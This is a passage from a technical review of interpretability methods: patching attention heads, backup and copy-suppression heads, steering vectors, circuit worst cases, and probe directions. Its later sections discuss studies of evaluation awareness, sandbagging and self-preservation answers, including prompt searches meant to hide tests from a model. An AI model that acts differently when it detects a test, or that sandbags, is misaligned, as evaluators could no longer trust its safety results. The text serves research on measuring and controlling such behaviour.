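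Setting λ = +1 leaves the model unmodified, λ = 0 sets the activation to the midpoint between its values on the statement and its partner, and λ = −1 sets it to its value on the partner. For example, if a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, these settings give 3, 2 and 1. If m(x), the logit of the right verdict minus the logit of the wrong one, changes by g for each unit of λ, the signed effect is g(1 − λ).

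| Replacement | Dose, true statement | Effect | Dose, false statement | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's activation | −1 | 2g | −1 | 2g |
| Average of 2 | 0 | g | 0 | g |
| Zero | −2 | 3g | +2 | −g |

The neuron helps the model reach the right verdict on both statements. Replacing its activation with zero makes it look harmful on the false one, because zero is even further from the true statement's activation than the neuron's own value of 1. Replacing it with an average can cause the same problem. If another pair of statements has activations of 3 and 2.5, replacing both with an average of 2 gives doses of −3 and +3.

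An apparent change of sign between prompts may therefore come from the replacement rule rather than the component. The distortion at large doses is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because Ahmad and colleagues found that responses level off beyond λ = −1. Still, a sign change is worth checking with a second kind of replacement, preferably the partner's activation, which gives every pair the same dose.

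### What an average hides

Suppose that an experimenter replaces a head on 100 prompts and finds a signed effect of +1.0 on 60 of them and −1.5 on the other 40. The average is

(60 × 1.0 − 40 × 1.5) / 100 = 0

The experimenter may conclude that the head does nothing, although it has a sizeable effect on every prompt. The average absolute effect is 1.2, which shows that the head matters but not that it helps on some prompts and hurts on others.

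As in the toy example with one adjustable intensity, the sign of the average depends on the mix of prompts. The average would be +0.5 with 80 prompts of the first kind and 20 of the second, and −0.5 with 40 and 60. Reporting the whole distribution avoids this problem and needs no extra runs.

### Heads that lower the right answer

GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues tested it on 100,000 sentences about two people and found that the model favoured the right name 99.3 percent of the time, by an average of 3.56 logits. To find the heads responsible, they used path patching, which changes only what a head sends directly to the output and leaves the other heads as they were.

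Replacing any of three heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the number before the point is the layer) greatly reduced the preference for the right name. Wang and colleagues called these heads name movers because they attend to a name and copy it to the output. Replacing heads 10.7 and 11.10 increased the preference. These negative name movers lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that this helps the model avoid overconfidence, since training penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

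A head that reliably works against the right answer looks like a defect, but the name sentences are a narrow set of prompts. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it improves the model's predictions overall. It does so in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
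2. The head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

To estimate how much of the head's behavior this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except suppress words the model was already predicting. They compared this with a baseline in which the head's whole direct effect was replaced by its average. Suppression alone preserved 76.9 percent of the effect, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

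The sign of the head's effect therefore depends on whether the repeated word is the right answer. Suppressing that word helps in "All's fair in love and war", where it is wrong, and hurts in the sentence about Mary and John, where the right answer is a name that has already appeared. But if m(x) were the logit of the word that the earlier layers are copying, the effect would be negative in both sentences. Some sign changes disappear when the experimenter chooses an output measure that more closely matches what the component does.

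McDougall and colleagues also sampled from the completions that the head improves most, and 80 percent of the sample were cases of copy suppression. Because the sample included only completions that the head improves, we can't use that figure to estimate how often the head hurts.

Later work extends the idea to other prompts and models. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) hypothesizes that heads like 10.7 suppress copying of any kind. Researchers had previously credited these heads with suppressing false statements in a prompt. If the hypothesis is right, such a head should make the model more accurate when the prompt contains a falsehood and less accurate when it contains the correct fact.

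*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) looked for suppressing heads in three models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, again using sentences with two names. In each model, the paper selected the head that, when replaced by its average output, most weakened the preference for the right name over the repeated one. All three heads attend strongly to the second mention of the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, and help by lowering that name's score. The negative heads in GPT-2 small also suppress a name in such sentences, but they hurt the prediction because they suppress the right name.

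Copy suppression appears even in very small models trained to sort lists. According to *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), the suppressing head works alongside the copying head instead of after it, and only slightly adjusts its output.

### Later layers that make up for a missing head

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three name movers from GPT-2 small changes its preference for the right name in the name sentences by only 0.28, from an original 2.57. Eight backup heads, which normally contribute little, make up for much of the loss.

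An invented set of contributions to the logit difference shows how little of a head's direct effect may be visible.

| Source of the contribution | Normal run | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | +3.0 | 0 |
| Negative heads | −1.0 | 0 |
| Backup heads | 0 | +1.7 |
| Everything else | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | 2.5 | 2.2 |

The name movers contribute 3.0 directly, but their signed effect is only 0.3 because other heads compensate when they are removed. Part of this compensation comes from the negative heads, which no longer have a copied name to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39 percent of the compensation in GPT-2 small to the negative heads. If the backup heads in the example had risen to 2.6 instead of 1.7, the total would have increased to 3.1, and the name movers would have had a negative effect even though they write the correct name.

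*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found the same kind of compensation between whole attention layers when models recall facts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for individual heads in Pythia-1B over a million tokens of ordinary text. Many heads in the later layers had backups, but these compensated only partly, leaving a small but noticeable change in the output.

Gong and colleagues search for backup heads by measuring each head twice, once with the name movers in place and once without them. If E is the size of the change in the output when the experimenter removes head u, the score is

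E(removing u, with the name movers already gone) − E(removing u from the intact model)

A backup head scores high because it matters much more in the second situation. With this score, a randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that uses only the intact model.

As a control, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that came closest to the name movers in depth and in how much their removal disturbed the output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers lowered the 94 percent to about 40, which is no better than guessing. So the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. The score measures only the size of each change, though, so it doesn't show whether a head starts to help or to hurt.

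Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups lie idle until something fails. They argue that the later components react to the earlier signal all the time, roughly along a straight line:

E(λ) = b + γλ

Here E is the later component's contribution to the right verdict, λ is the dose on the earlier component, and b and γ are constants. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight. One counterweight in Gemma-2-9B contributed −2.1 in the normal model and +3.9 under a strong enough dose. Of the 81 directions (single neurons or combinations of them) that the signal could reach in four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights.

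Lines fitted at three doses explained 65 to 91 percent of the variance at two doses in between, depending on the model. This is good evidence for a smooth response on one task, judging statements true or false. The proportion of counterweights is less informative because the 81 directions all had effects on words such as "true" and "false" that were easy to read from the weights.

The straight line is compatible with much of what Gong and colleagues found. With b = 1 and γ = −1, a component contributes 0 in the normal model (λ = 1) and +1 when the signal is gone (λ = 0). If we measure it only at those two points, it looks exactly like a dormant backup that has switched on. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that layers correct one another several times on nearly every token in ordinary runs, which supports the idea of constant interaction.

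A later component's effect therefore depends on what earlier components are doing. Since the prompt can change what they do, the later component's effect may have opposite signs on two prompts even though the component itself hasn't changed.

### Steering vectors that push the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering vectors on 40 sets of two-choice questions with the chat models Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. To make each vector, they subtracted the model's activation when it gave one answer from its activation when it gave the other, then averaged the differences over many questions.

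Each vector was added to the model's activations at seven strengths, from −1.5 to +1.5, and a line was fitted to the logit difference between the answers. A positive slope means that the vector pushes the model towards the intended behaviour on that question. Every set of questions included some with negative slopes, and in several sets almost half were negative. Earlier work had mostly reported averages, which did not reveal this.

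Some of the reversals came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues assigned the intended answer to "A" or "B" at random so that the vector would not encode one of the letters. Even so, many vectors worked much better when the intended answer had a particular letter, or was "Yes" instead of "No". Suppose a vector raises the intended answer by 0.3 and, separately, raises "A" by 1.0. The slope would be +1.3 when the intended answer is "A" and −0.7 when it is "B". If each letter is the intended answer half the time, the average slope is +0.3, but the vector has the wrong effect on half the questions. In many sets, though, these biases left much of the variation unexplained.

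*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) varied the kind of prompt used to make the vectors. Every kind gave a positive average effect, but the effect was reversed on 29 to 43 percent of the questions. If the effects were normally distributed, the average would be only about 0.2 to 0.6 standard deviations above zero. Tiny and large reversals count equally toward the percentage, so it is best to report their size as well.

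The same paper found that when the activation differences used to make the vector mostly point the same way, the vector tends to have a stronger effect and reverse on fewer questions. A thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), looks for further predictors of reliability in the geometry of the activations.

The model's responses have no noise, so a negative slope on one question reflects a real effect on that question. By contrast, a neuron's apparent change of sign on a single trial may be noise.

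### The worst inputs for a circuit

Researchers often move from studying single components to studying a circuit, a small set of components that they believe performs a task. They test the circuit by replacing everything outside it and checking whether the output stays the same, usually on average over many prompts.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked at the worst cases instead. They tested three published circuits: one for the name sentences, one that predicts the next parameter in the description of a Python function, and one that completes phrases such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. For each, they took 1,000 normal prompts and 1,000 prompts to supply the replacement activations, then combined them in all possible ways to make a million pairs. They measured the KL divergence between the full model's output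 and the circuit's.

They also ran a version with the stricter pairing that the original researchers had used. In the name task, for example, both prompts in a pair had to mention the same place and object.

| Circuit | Mean, any pairing | Worst, any pairing | Mean, original pairing | Worst, original pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Python parameters | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
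| Later years | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

Under the original pairing, the worst name case was 15 times the mean and about 15 standard deviations above it. The worst Python case was about nine standard deviations above the mean. The circuit for years did much better, and its most likely answer was an acceptable year even in the ten worst cases.

The prompts on which the circuit failed were ordinary. In one, Jacob gives a necklace to someone after he and Stephen have had fun at the house. The full model predicts "Stephen", but the circuit predicts "Jacob". The circuit did especially badly on sentences about a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that components outside it matter more when the object is romantic. The prompts included only eight different objects, so other objects may well cause trouble too.

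uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found these cases by random sampling, with no gradients or evolution. They proved how many samples are needed for a given level of confidence. About 1,050 independent samples, for example, give a 95 percent chance of a valid upper bound on the 99th percentile, if one allows a margin of half a percentage point. But this says nothing about the rarest 1 percent, where the maximum lies. In their own results, the list of the ten worst name pairs under the original pairing stops at 7.07, although the summary statistics give a maximum of 8.83. The two probably come from different samples, in which case the maximum changed a good deal from one sample to the next.

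More recent work tests circuits on a wider range of inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) finds a circuit on one variant of a task's prompts and tries it on the others. To avoid mistaking chance variation for failure, the paper resamples the 200 test prompts for each variant and measures how much the result varies. This sets an allowance, typically 5.6 percentage points, and the circuit fails on a new variant only if it falls short by more than that.

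*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to prove that a circuit is robust, meaning that its output stays within a tolerance δ of the full model's output for every input in a continuous region. Such a proof rules out exceptions in that region, which no search can do. This approach is less suited to text, because prompts are separate points and a small region around one prompt's embeddings may not contain any other prompt.

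A search for worst cases also needs a sensible score. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a prompt on which a circuit's error was 0.267 with 31 connections but about 80 with more, although adding connections should have reduced the error. The paper tentatively attributes this to the score dividing by a number that is nearly zero on some prompts. An algorithm that searched for the highest error would favor such prompts.

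### Evolving prompts for one head

An experimenter could combine activation patching with the kind of prompt search used in ContextBench and ADAPT by evolving prompts with s(c, x) as the score. None of the studies above does this, so what follows is a proposed procedure rather than an established one.

1. The experimenter fixes the component, the replacement rule and the output measure. If the rule uses another prompt's activation, the way of making that prompt must also stay fixed, or the search may improve its score just by finding an unusual partner.
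2. The experimenter defines the search space, such as the name sentences with any names, places and objects, preceded by up to 20 words of free text.
3. The algorithm draws 50 random prompts. It runs the model twice on each, once normally and once with the component replaced, and subtracts.
4. It discards prompts that are too improbable as text or that no longer have a clear right answer.
5. It keeps the ten best, makes new prompts by changing words or exchanging parts, and repeats this for a set number of generations.
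6. The experimenter runs the whole search again, this time breeding from the lowest scores.

The lowering run can always reach zero, because the signed effect is zero on any prompt where the head's activation equals the replacement, just as a laser at 0 mW had no effect in the mouse. So only a result clearly below zero shows that the head hurts on some prompts.

Head 10.7 would be a good first test because we already know much of what the search should find. If m(x) is the log-probability of the correct next word, the raising run should find text in which the earlier layers wrongly predict a repeated word, and the lowering run should find text in which the repeated word is correct. A search that failed to find either would be hard to trust on an unfamiliar head.

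Without a limit on cross-entropy, the search will probably end in gibberish, and we learn little about ordinary use from a sign change there. Even with the limit, a fluent prompt can change the right answer or exploit a second sense of a word, as the search did with "rash" in ContextBench, so someone has to read the final prompts.

**Held-out prompts.** In a brain, the experimenter retests the winning pattern to remove the bias from noise. With an attention head, a retest would return exactly the same number, but the experimenter could still draw the wrong explanation from a few winning prompts. If several of them mention a kiss, the experimenter should write new sentences, half with a kiss and half with some other object, and measure the head's effect on all of them. These sentences must play no part in the search.

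An algorithm that tries thousands of prompts will find some with a positive effect and some with a negative one for almost any head. The range for the chosen head therefore means little until the experimenter has run the same search on random heads, preferably from nearby layers and with a similar average effect. If the random heads' effects range from −0.4 to +0.4, a range of −0.5 to +0.5 for the chosen head is not unusual. A check that takes less compute is to replace the random heads on the prompts found for the chosen head, as with the passenger units in the laser experiment. This shows whether every head has a large effect on those prompts, but not how large an effect a search could have found for the other heads.

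The experimenter should also spend the same number of runs on random prompts from the same search space. If evolution does no better, it isn't worth using. Simple templates may not need a search at all. A sentence with two of 100 names, one of eight places and one of eight objects has 633,600 versions, and testing all of them in a small model takes only slightly more runs than the million pairs in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. Evolution becomes useful when the prompt includes free text, because nobody can test every version.

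There is less reason to avoid gradients in a model than in a brain, because anyone who can replace a model's activations usually has its weights and can compute gradients too. A method like EPO could score prompts by the signed effect and use gradients to shortlist new tokens. The gradient-free version is simpler to build and also works with software that lets the experimenter change activations but not compute gradients. For a large model with long prompts, it may be the only version that fits in memory, because computing gradients takes much more of it. But it will probably need more runs, and an experimenter who can do both should compare them.

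### What each method can answer, and its cost

Patching on fixed prompts shows how strong a component's effect usually is and how often it is positive or negative, if the prompts are a fair sample of the text that matters. A search can't measure either, because it selects for unusual prompts. The combined search shows how strong the effect can get in each direction, which a fixed set will probably miss if the prompts that produce the strongest effects are rare. If one prompt in 100,000 reverses the effect, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1 percent chance of including one.

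The run counts below are for GPT-2 small. Each pass through the model counts as one run, and the totals exclude the runs needed to compute average activations.

| Method | Example | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Patching one head | 1,000 prompts | 2,000 |
| Patching all 144 heads | 1,000 prompts | 145,000 |
| Search for backups of three heads | 1,000 prompts | 284,000 |
| Worst case of one circuit | 1,000 × 1,000 pairs | About 1,002,000 |
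| Evolving prompts for one head | 50 prompts, 100 generations, both directions | 20,000 |
| The same, with five starts and ten control heads | 11 heads | 1,100,000 |

A single search takes little compute, but making its result believable requires multiple starts and controls, which multiply the compute by 55. One start would not be enough because EPO reached very different activations from different random starts.

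It is probably best to patch many heads on ordinary prompts first, then run the search only on the few whose effects vary most or that matter most for some decision. If the search finds that a head hurts whenever the prompt has a certain feature, the experimenter can patch that head on ordinary text with the feature to see whether the reversal also happens in text that people write. Counting how often the feature occurs would show how much the reversal matters.

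## Probe directions tested by searching over prompts

Researchers who patch an attention head start with a component and try to find out what it does. Many others start with a property, such as whether a prompt comes from a test, and look for a direction in the model's activations that tracks it. They often then try to change the model's behaviour by shifting the activations along that direction. This can only work if the model uses the direction, and a direction can track a property perfectly without the model using it.

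### From prompts to a direction

A language model's activation at one token is a long list of numbers, h. A linear probing classifier learns a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum w · h is high for examples with the property and low for examples without it. The weights w are the direction. A simpler method needs no training. The experimenter averages the activations over each group of examples and subtracts:

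v = (mean of h with the property) − (mean of h without it)

The score of a new activation is then v · h. Researchers usually summarise such scores with AUROC, the probability that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used differences of means to study evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its safety results will be misleading, so a direction that revealed or controlled this ability would be valuable.

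Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (2, 0) on ordinary prompts and (2, 5) on tests, and the later layers output three times the first number. The second number separates the two kinds of prompt perfectly, but the output is 6 for both and would still be 6 if the experimenter changed the second number to 100. Real activations can also contain unused information, such as leftovers from earlier processing, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

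The layers where a property is readable can also differ from the layers where changing it has an effect. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that one property could be read almost perfectly at every layer of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text, but interventions had by far their clearest effect around layer 5. In part of another model, BAGEL, the property was readable in some layers, but pushing along a single direction had no effect.

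Inspecting the classifier's weights does not help much in finding the latents that affect the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a true/false classifier's direction into SAE latents and removed different sets of them. Removing the latents closest to the direction flipped the model's behaviour only about a third as often as removing a set chosen partly for how the latents activate on real text, and even that set flipped it just 17.6 percent of the time.

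### Control tasks, removal tests and wording

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, which check whether a classifier's high score reflects the model or the classifier itself. A classifier flexible enough to learn random labels can score well on almost anything, so the experimenter also trains it on random labels and subtracts that score from its score on the real labels.

Control tasks don't show whether a model uses the property a probe detects. To test for use, researchers delete the property from the activations and check whether behaviour changes, as in the amnesic probing of Elazar and colleagues (2021). *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tried this with an evaluation-awareness direction in a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Suppressing the direction barely changed the rate of self-preserving answers, but amplifying it lowered the rate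 from 56.7 to 39.9 percent. Before the intervention, the model used words about being tested in only 0.8 percent of its reasoning, so there may have been little awareness to remove. An experimenter who tests only for a decrease can miss a real influence, as with a silent neuron.

An earlier problem is that many of these directions depend on how the experimenter words the prompts. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six announcements of an evaluation and six of ordinary use, wrapped the same tasks in all 36 combinations, and obtained a direction from each. Two directions from the same wording but different tasks were almost identical (cosine 0.9995), while directions from different wordings had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

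The wording also determined whether larger models seemed more or less aware. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between size and score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive for 21 wordings and negative for 15. Four models are few for a correlation, but each wording's trend largely reappeared when Noël split the scoring prompts in half. So a pair of contrast prompts has the same weakness as any other fixed test pattern. A fair comparison between models would need about nine wordings by Noël's more generous estimate, and many more by the stricter one.

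The usual score also contains selection bias. It is taken from the layer where AUROC is furthest from 0.5, above or below, so a meaningless direction can score well by chance at one of the many layers. When Noël scrambled the labels behind one study's published directions, the scores still reached 70 to 116 percent of the published ones. The test prompts were also easy to separate, since a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.993. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* similarly found that these probes respond mostly to the structured format of benchmarks.

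### A search that lowers the direction

A prompt search can also test a direction. If the model's judgement that it is being tested depends on the direction, a prompt that lowers the direction's score should weaken that judgement. Mody, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Targeted Activations*, ran this test on Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation with the sign of the activation term reversed to find fluent prompts that lower the target activation. Using the finished prompt requires no access to the model's internals.

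They built the target in five ways:

- a difference of mean activations between evaluation prompts and other prompts;
- the size of the activation within a subspace, meaning along a small set of directions taken together;
- one SAE latent;
- one neuron;
- a logit in the model's output that expresses its judgement.

The search lowered the evaluation-awareness signal to about seven standard deviations below average (a z-score of −7). It could also turn the SAE latent off completely while leaving other latents largely unchanged. From these results alone, an experimenter might well conclude that the search had found a way to hide tests from a model.

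Mody and colleagues then repeated the search on a random direction, unrelated to evaluations. The search suppressed it just as strongly, and the resulting prompts shifted the model's behaviour just as much.

This makes sense because a search through so many prompts can find extreme scores along nearly any direction, as with randomly chosen attention heads. A z-score of −7 would be extremely rare for a randomly chosen text, but here it mostly reflects how extensively the algorithm searched. The prompts that reach it are also unusual, and unusual text can change a model's output for many reasons.

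Another problem with a free search is that it edits the same text the model judges. If the algorithm turns an exam question into gardening advice, the model will be right to stop calling it a test, whether or not the direction influenced its judgement. Mody and colleagues therefore kept a real evaluation passage in the prompt and let the search change only the text before it. When the search lowered the direction under this constraint, the model's judgement that it was seeing an evaluation no longer fell but rose slightly.

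This is good evidence that using prompts to lower the score along the direction does not reliably change the judgement. It is weaker evidence that the direction has no effect, because a strange prefix might itself look like part of a test and raise the judgement, which could cancel a real decrease caused by the lower score. To separate these two effects, the experimenter has to leave the prompt unchanged and subtract the direction from the activations.

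The search's other results are also mixed. The single neuron responded to evaluation text in both models but had no causal effect on the judgement in either. Mody and colleagues also scanned ordinary text from the Pile and found passages that lowered activation along the internal direction about as well as the optimised prompts did, so the search added little there.

### When the direction does affect behaviour

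An intervention on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a similar result for a different behaviour, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). *eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* describes a direction that detected evaluation wording with an AUROC of about 0.81. Steering along this direction at increasing strengths had no effect on sandbagging. The direction also failed to predict which questions the model would sandbag on, with an AUROC of 0.54 against 0.48 for a baseline.

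Steering worked in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, where adding a vector made a model act during tests as it would in ordinary use. But the researchers had first trained the model to behave differently in the two situations. Perhaps such a direction controls behaviour only in a model that has learned to act on the difference, and the small Llama models have not learned to do this.

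*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, which also uses a model trained for the purpose, separates a direction for recognising the situation from a direction for choosing the action. Steering along one of the recognition directions increased test-like behaviour without a matching increase in talk about tests. A single difference of means can mix recognition with action, so it may identify the situation very well and still be a poor way to change what the model does.

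### Placebo directions as a control

The random direction in the Llama experiment is a placebo. It goes through the same procedure as the target but lacks the property that is supposed to matter. If Δ(d) is the change in behaviour caused by the prompts found for direction d, the effect specific to the target is

Δ(target) − average of Δ(placebo)

In an invented example, prompts that lower a model's activation along an evaluation direction reduce its judgement that it is being tested from 0.70 to 0.40, an effect of −0.30 compared with no prompt. If placebo prompts also reduce the judgement to 0.40, the effect specific to lowering that activation is zero.

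A single placebo doesn't show how much placebos vary. With 19 placebos, a target with no special effect would have a one in 20 chance of producing the largest decrease, which matches the usual significance threshold. Each placebo search should use the same number of rounds, fluency limit and method for choosing the final prompt as the target search.

Placebos are just as useful in steering, where the simplest kind is a random vector of the same length as the real one. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), such vectors left Gemma-2-9B's rating at about 3.22, while a vector for analogies raised it to 3.94. The difference is clear, but matching only the length may make the test too easy, because later layers may hardly respond to a random direction. The placebo would then disturb the model less than the real vector does.

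*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) uses a stricter version to test whether models detect an injected "pain" direction. For each model and strength, it rescales three random directions until the size of their effect on next-token probabilities is within 3 percent of the real direction's. If the model still responds differently to the real direction, the size of the disturbance can't be the reason.

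### Prompts optimised against sycophancy

Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, report a much more successful search. They looked for prompts that reduce sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinion), hallucination (choosing false answers to factual questions) and myopic reward (preferring a short-term gain). They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

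Their two methods differ in how they build the direction v. RESGA uses a difference of mean activations. SAEGA combines the 20 SAE latents whose activations differ most between examples with and without the behaviour. Both then use Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation to find eight-token prompts t that maximise

f(t) = −(h(t) · v) / |h(t)|

where h(t) is the activation at the last token and |h(t)| is its length. During the search, the prompts appear together with real questions from the task, so they have to work across many contexts.

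Saini and colleagues did try a random direction. The table gives the percentage of unwanted answers in each condition.

| Behaviour | Model | No added prompt | Random direction | RESGA | SAEGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Llama | 72.5 | 74.1 | 49.9 | 49.8 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen | 86.0 | 84.6 | 50.6 | 50.0 |
| Sycophancy | Gemma | 82.0 | 81.5 | 62.7 | 70.7 |
| Hallucination | Llama | 51.5 | 68.3 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
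| Hallucination | Qwen | 45.0 | 54.3 | 41.5 | 40.9 |
| Hallucination | Gemma | 58.0 | 84.7 | 51.2 | 49.1 |
| Myopic reward | Llama | 54.0 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 31.5 |
| Myopic reward | Qwen | 55.0 | 48.5 | 38.5 | 40.5 |
| Myopic reward | Gemma | 58.0 | 61.0 | 34.5 | 38.5 |

Both methods beat the placebo in all nine rows, so this search passed the test that the evaluation-awareness search failed. But on hallucination, the placebo itself raised the error rate by an average of 18 points, about three times as much as RESGA lowered it.

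The sycophancy results are less convincing than they look. Saini and colleagues treat 50 percent as ideal because a model at that level neither favours nor opposes the user's opinion. But a model would also score 50 percent if it ignored the question and guessed, or if it always answered "B" and "B" were the sycophantic option half the time. This is a real possibility, since they found that some prompts, especially from RESGA, work by inserting the letter of the other answer. Swapping the letters on every question and reporting how often the model picks each one would show whether this is happening.

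The way the final prompt was chosen may also matter. A run produces many candidates, and Saini and colleagues selected among them by their effect on behaviour in validation data. If the reported error rates come from the same data, they are somewhat too low. The direction also only had to supply promising candidates, because the final choice was based on measured behaviour. That could explain part of the disagreement with the Llama experiment. The placebo prompts' very high hallucination rates suggest that they did not go through the same selection, which would make the comparison in the table unfair to them.

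Using the direction still seems to have helped. RESGA did better in eight of the nine rows than a search that scored prompts directly by the model's answers. Replacing the gradient-guided changes with random ones also made the results worse, and sycophancy in Llama fell only to 68 percent. But ProTeGi, a method in which GPT-4o criticises and rewrites prompts, averaged 47.4 percent unwanted answers without using any internal direction, compared with 45.8 for RESGA and 46.4 for SAEGA. Access to the activations therefore added very little for someone who only wants better behaviour.

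### Reading, talking and steering in six models

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared three measures in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a direction for each layer from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested a test or ordinary use. The direction at the best layer separated benchmark questions from real user requests with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, while random directions stayed near 0.5.

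GPT-5.4 then rated, from 0 to 3, how clearly each answer expressed awareness of being tested. At least 93.9 percent of each model's answers got a zero. The direction's score for a prompt had a rank correlation of less than 0.19 with the rating, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well.

So many zeros make a high correlation impossible. If a share p of the answers get a rating above zero, and those ratings are all about equal, the rank correlation can't exceed roughly

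√(3p(1 − p))

For Qwen3-32B, where p is 5.3 percent, the measured correlation of 0.188 is nearly half the limit of about 0.39. For the Nemotron model, where p is 0.17 percent, even a perfect direction could reach only about 0.07. The random baseline supports the conclusion that the link is weak in most of the models, but the small correlations alone do not.

Heidari and colleagues got different results when they steered four of the models. Pushing towards the evaluation side raised the average rating by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Qwen3-32B responded irregularly and sometimes returned nothing. Pushing the other way did little, as one would expect when the ratings start near zero.

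A direction can therefore fail to predict a model's output even though steering along it can change that output. The correlation is measured over the small differences in activations that occur naturally among prompts, while steering can push activations far beyond that range.

However, Heidari and colleagues report random-direction controls only for reading and prediction, not for steering. Some of the increase could therefore come from disturbing the model, although random disturbance seems unlikely to make a model talk about tests specifically. A more serious limitation is that the rating measures what the model says. A vector built from prompts that mention evaluators may put the topic of evaluation into the answer without changing how the model would act in a test.

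The rating also depends heavily on the judge's instructions. On a looser 0-to-100 scale, GPT-5.4 scored 57 to 67 percent of the fine-tuned Olmo models' answers above zero, compared with 3 to 6 percent on the original scale. Most of the extra cases were about playing a role or following instructions, so the stricter scale seems better. Nobody rated the steered answers on the looser scale.

### Which method to use first

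| Method | What the experimenter changes | What a positive result establishes | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing classifier or difference of means | Nothing inside the model | The activations contain information that separates the examples | Scrambled labels, several wordings, a classifier that sees only the text |
| Input search | The prompt | Some prompt can move the direction or the behaviour this far | The same search on placebo directions, a fixed passage |
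| Intervention | The activations, with the prompt held constant | The output depends on the direction, on these prompts | Placebos with the same overall impact |

Reading the probe direction should come first because it takes one model run per prompt and can rule out a direction that only tracks wording or format. Intervening on the direction should usually come next. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of these methods, describes the same sequence, in which probing finds candidates and a causal test then checks whether they matter.

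As with attention heads, searching is best left until last, mainly because it takes so much computation. Testing one target direction and 19 placebos at five strengths on 200 prompts takes 20,000 interventions. With Saini and colleagues' settings, a search evaluates at least 100,000 candidate prompts per direction, or two million for all 20.

The exception is a direction that matters only on rare prompts. For such a direction, the experimenter can score prompts by how much removing it changes the output, as in the proposed search for attention heads, rather than by its activation.
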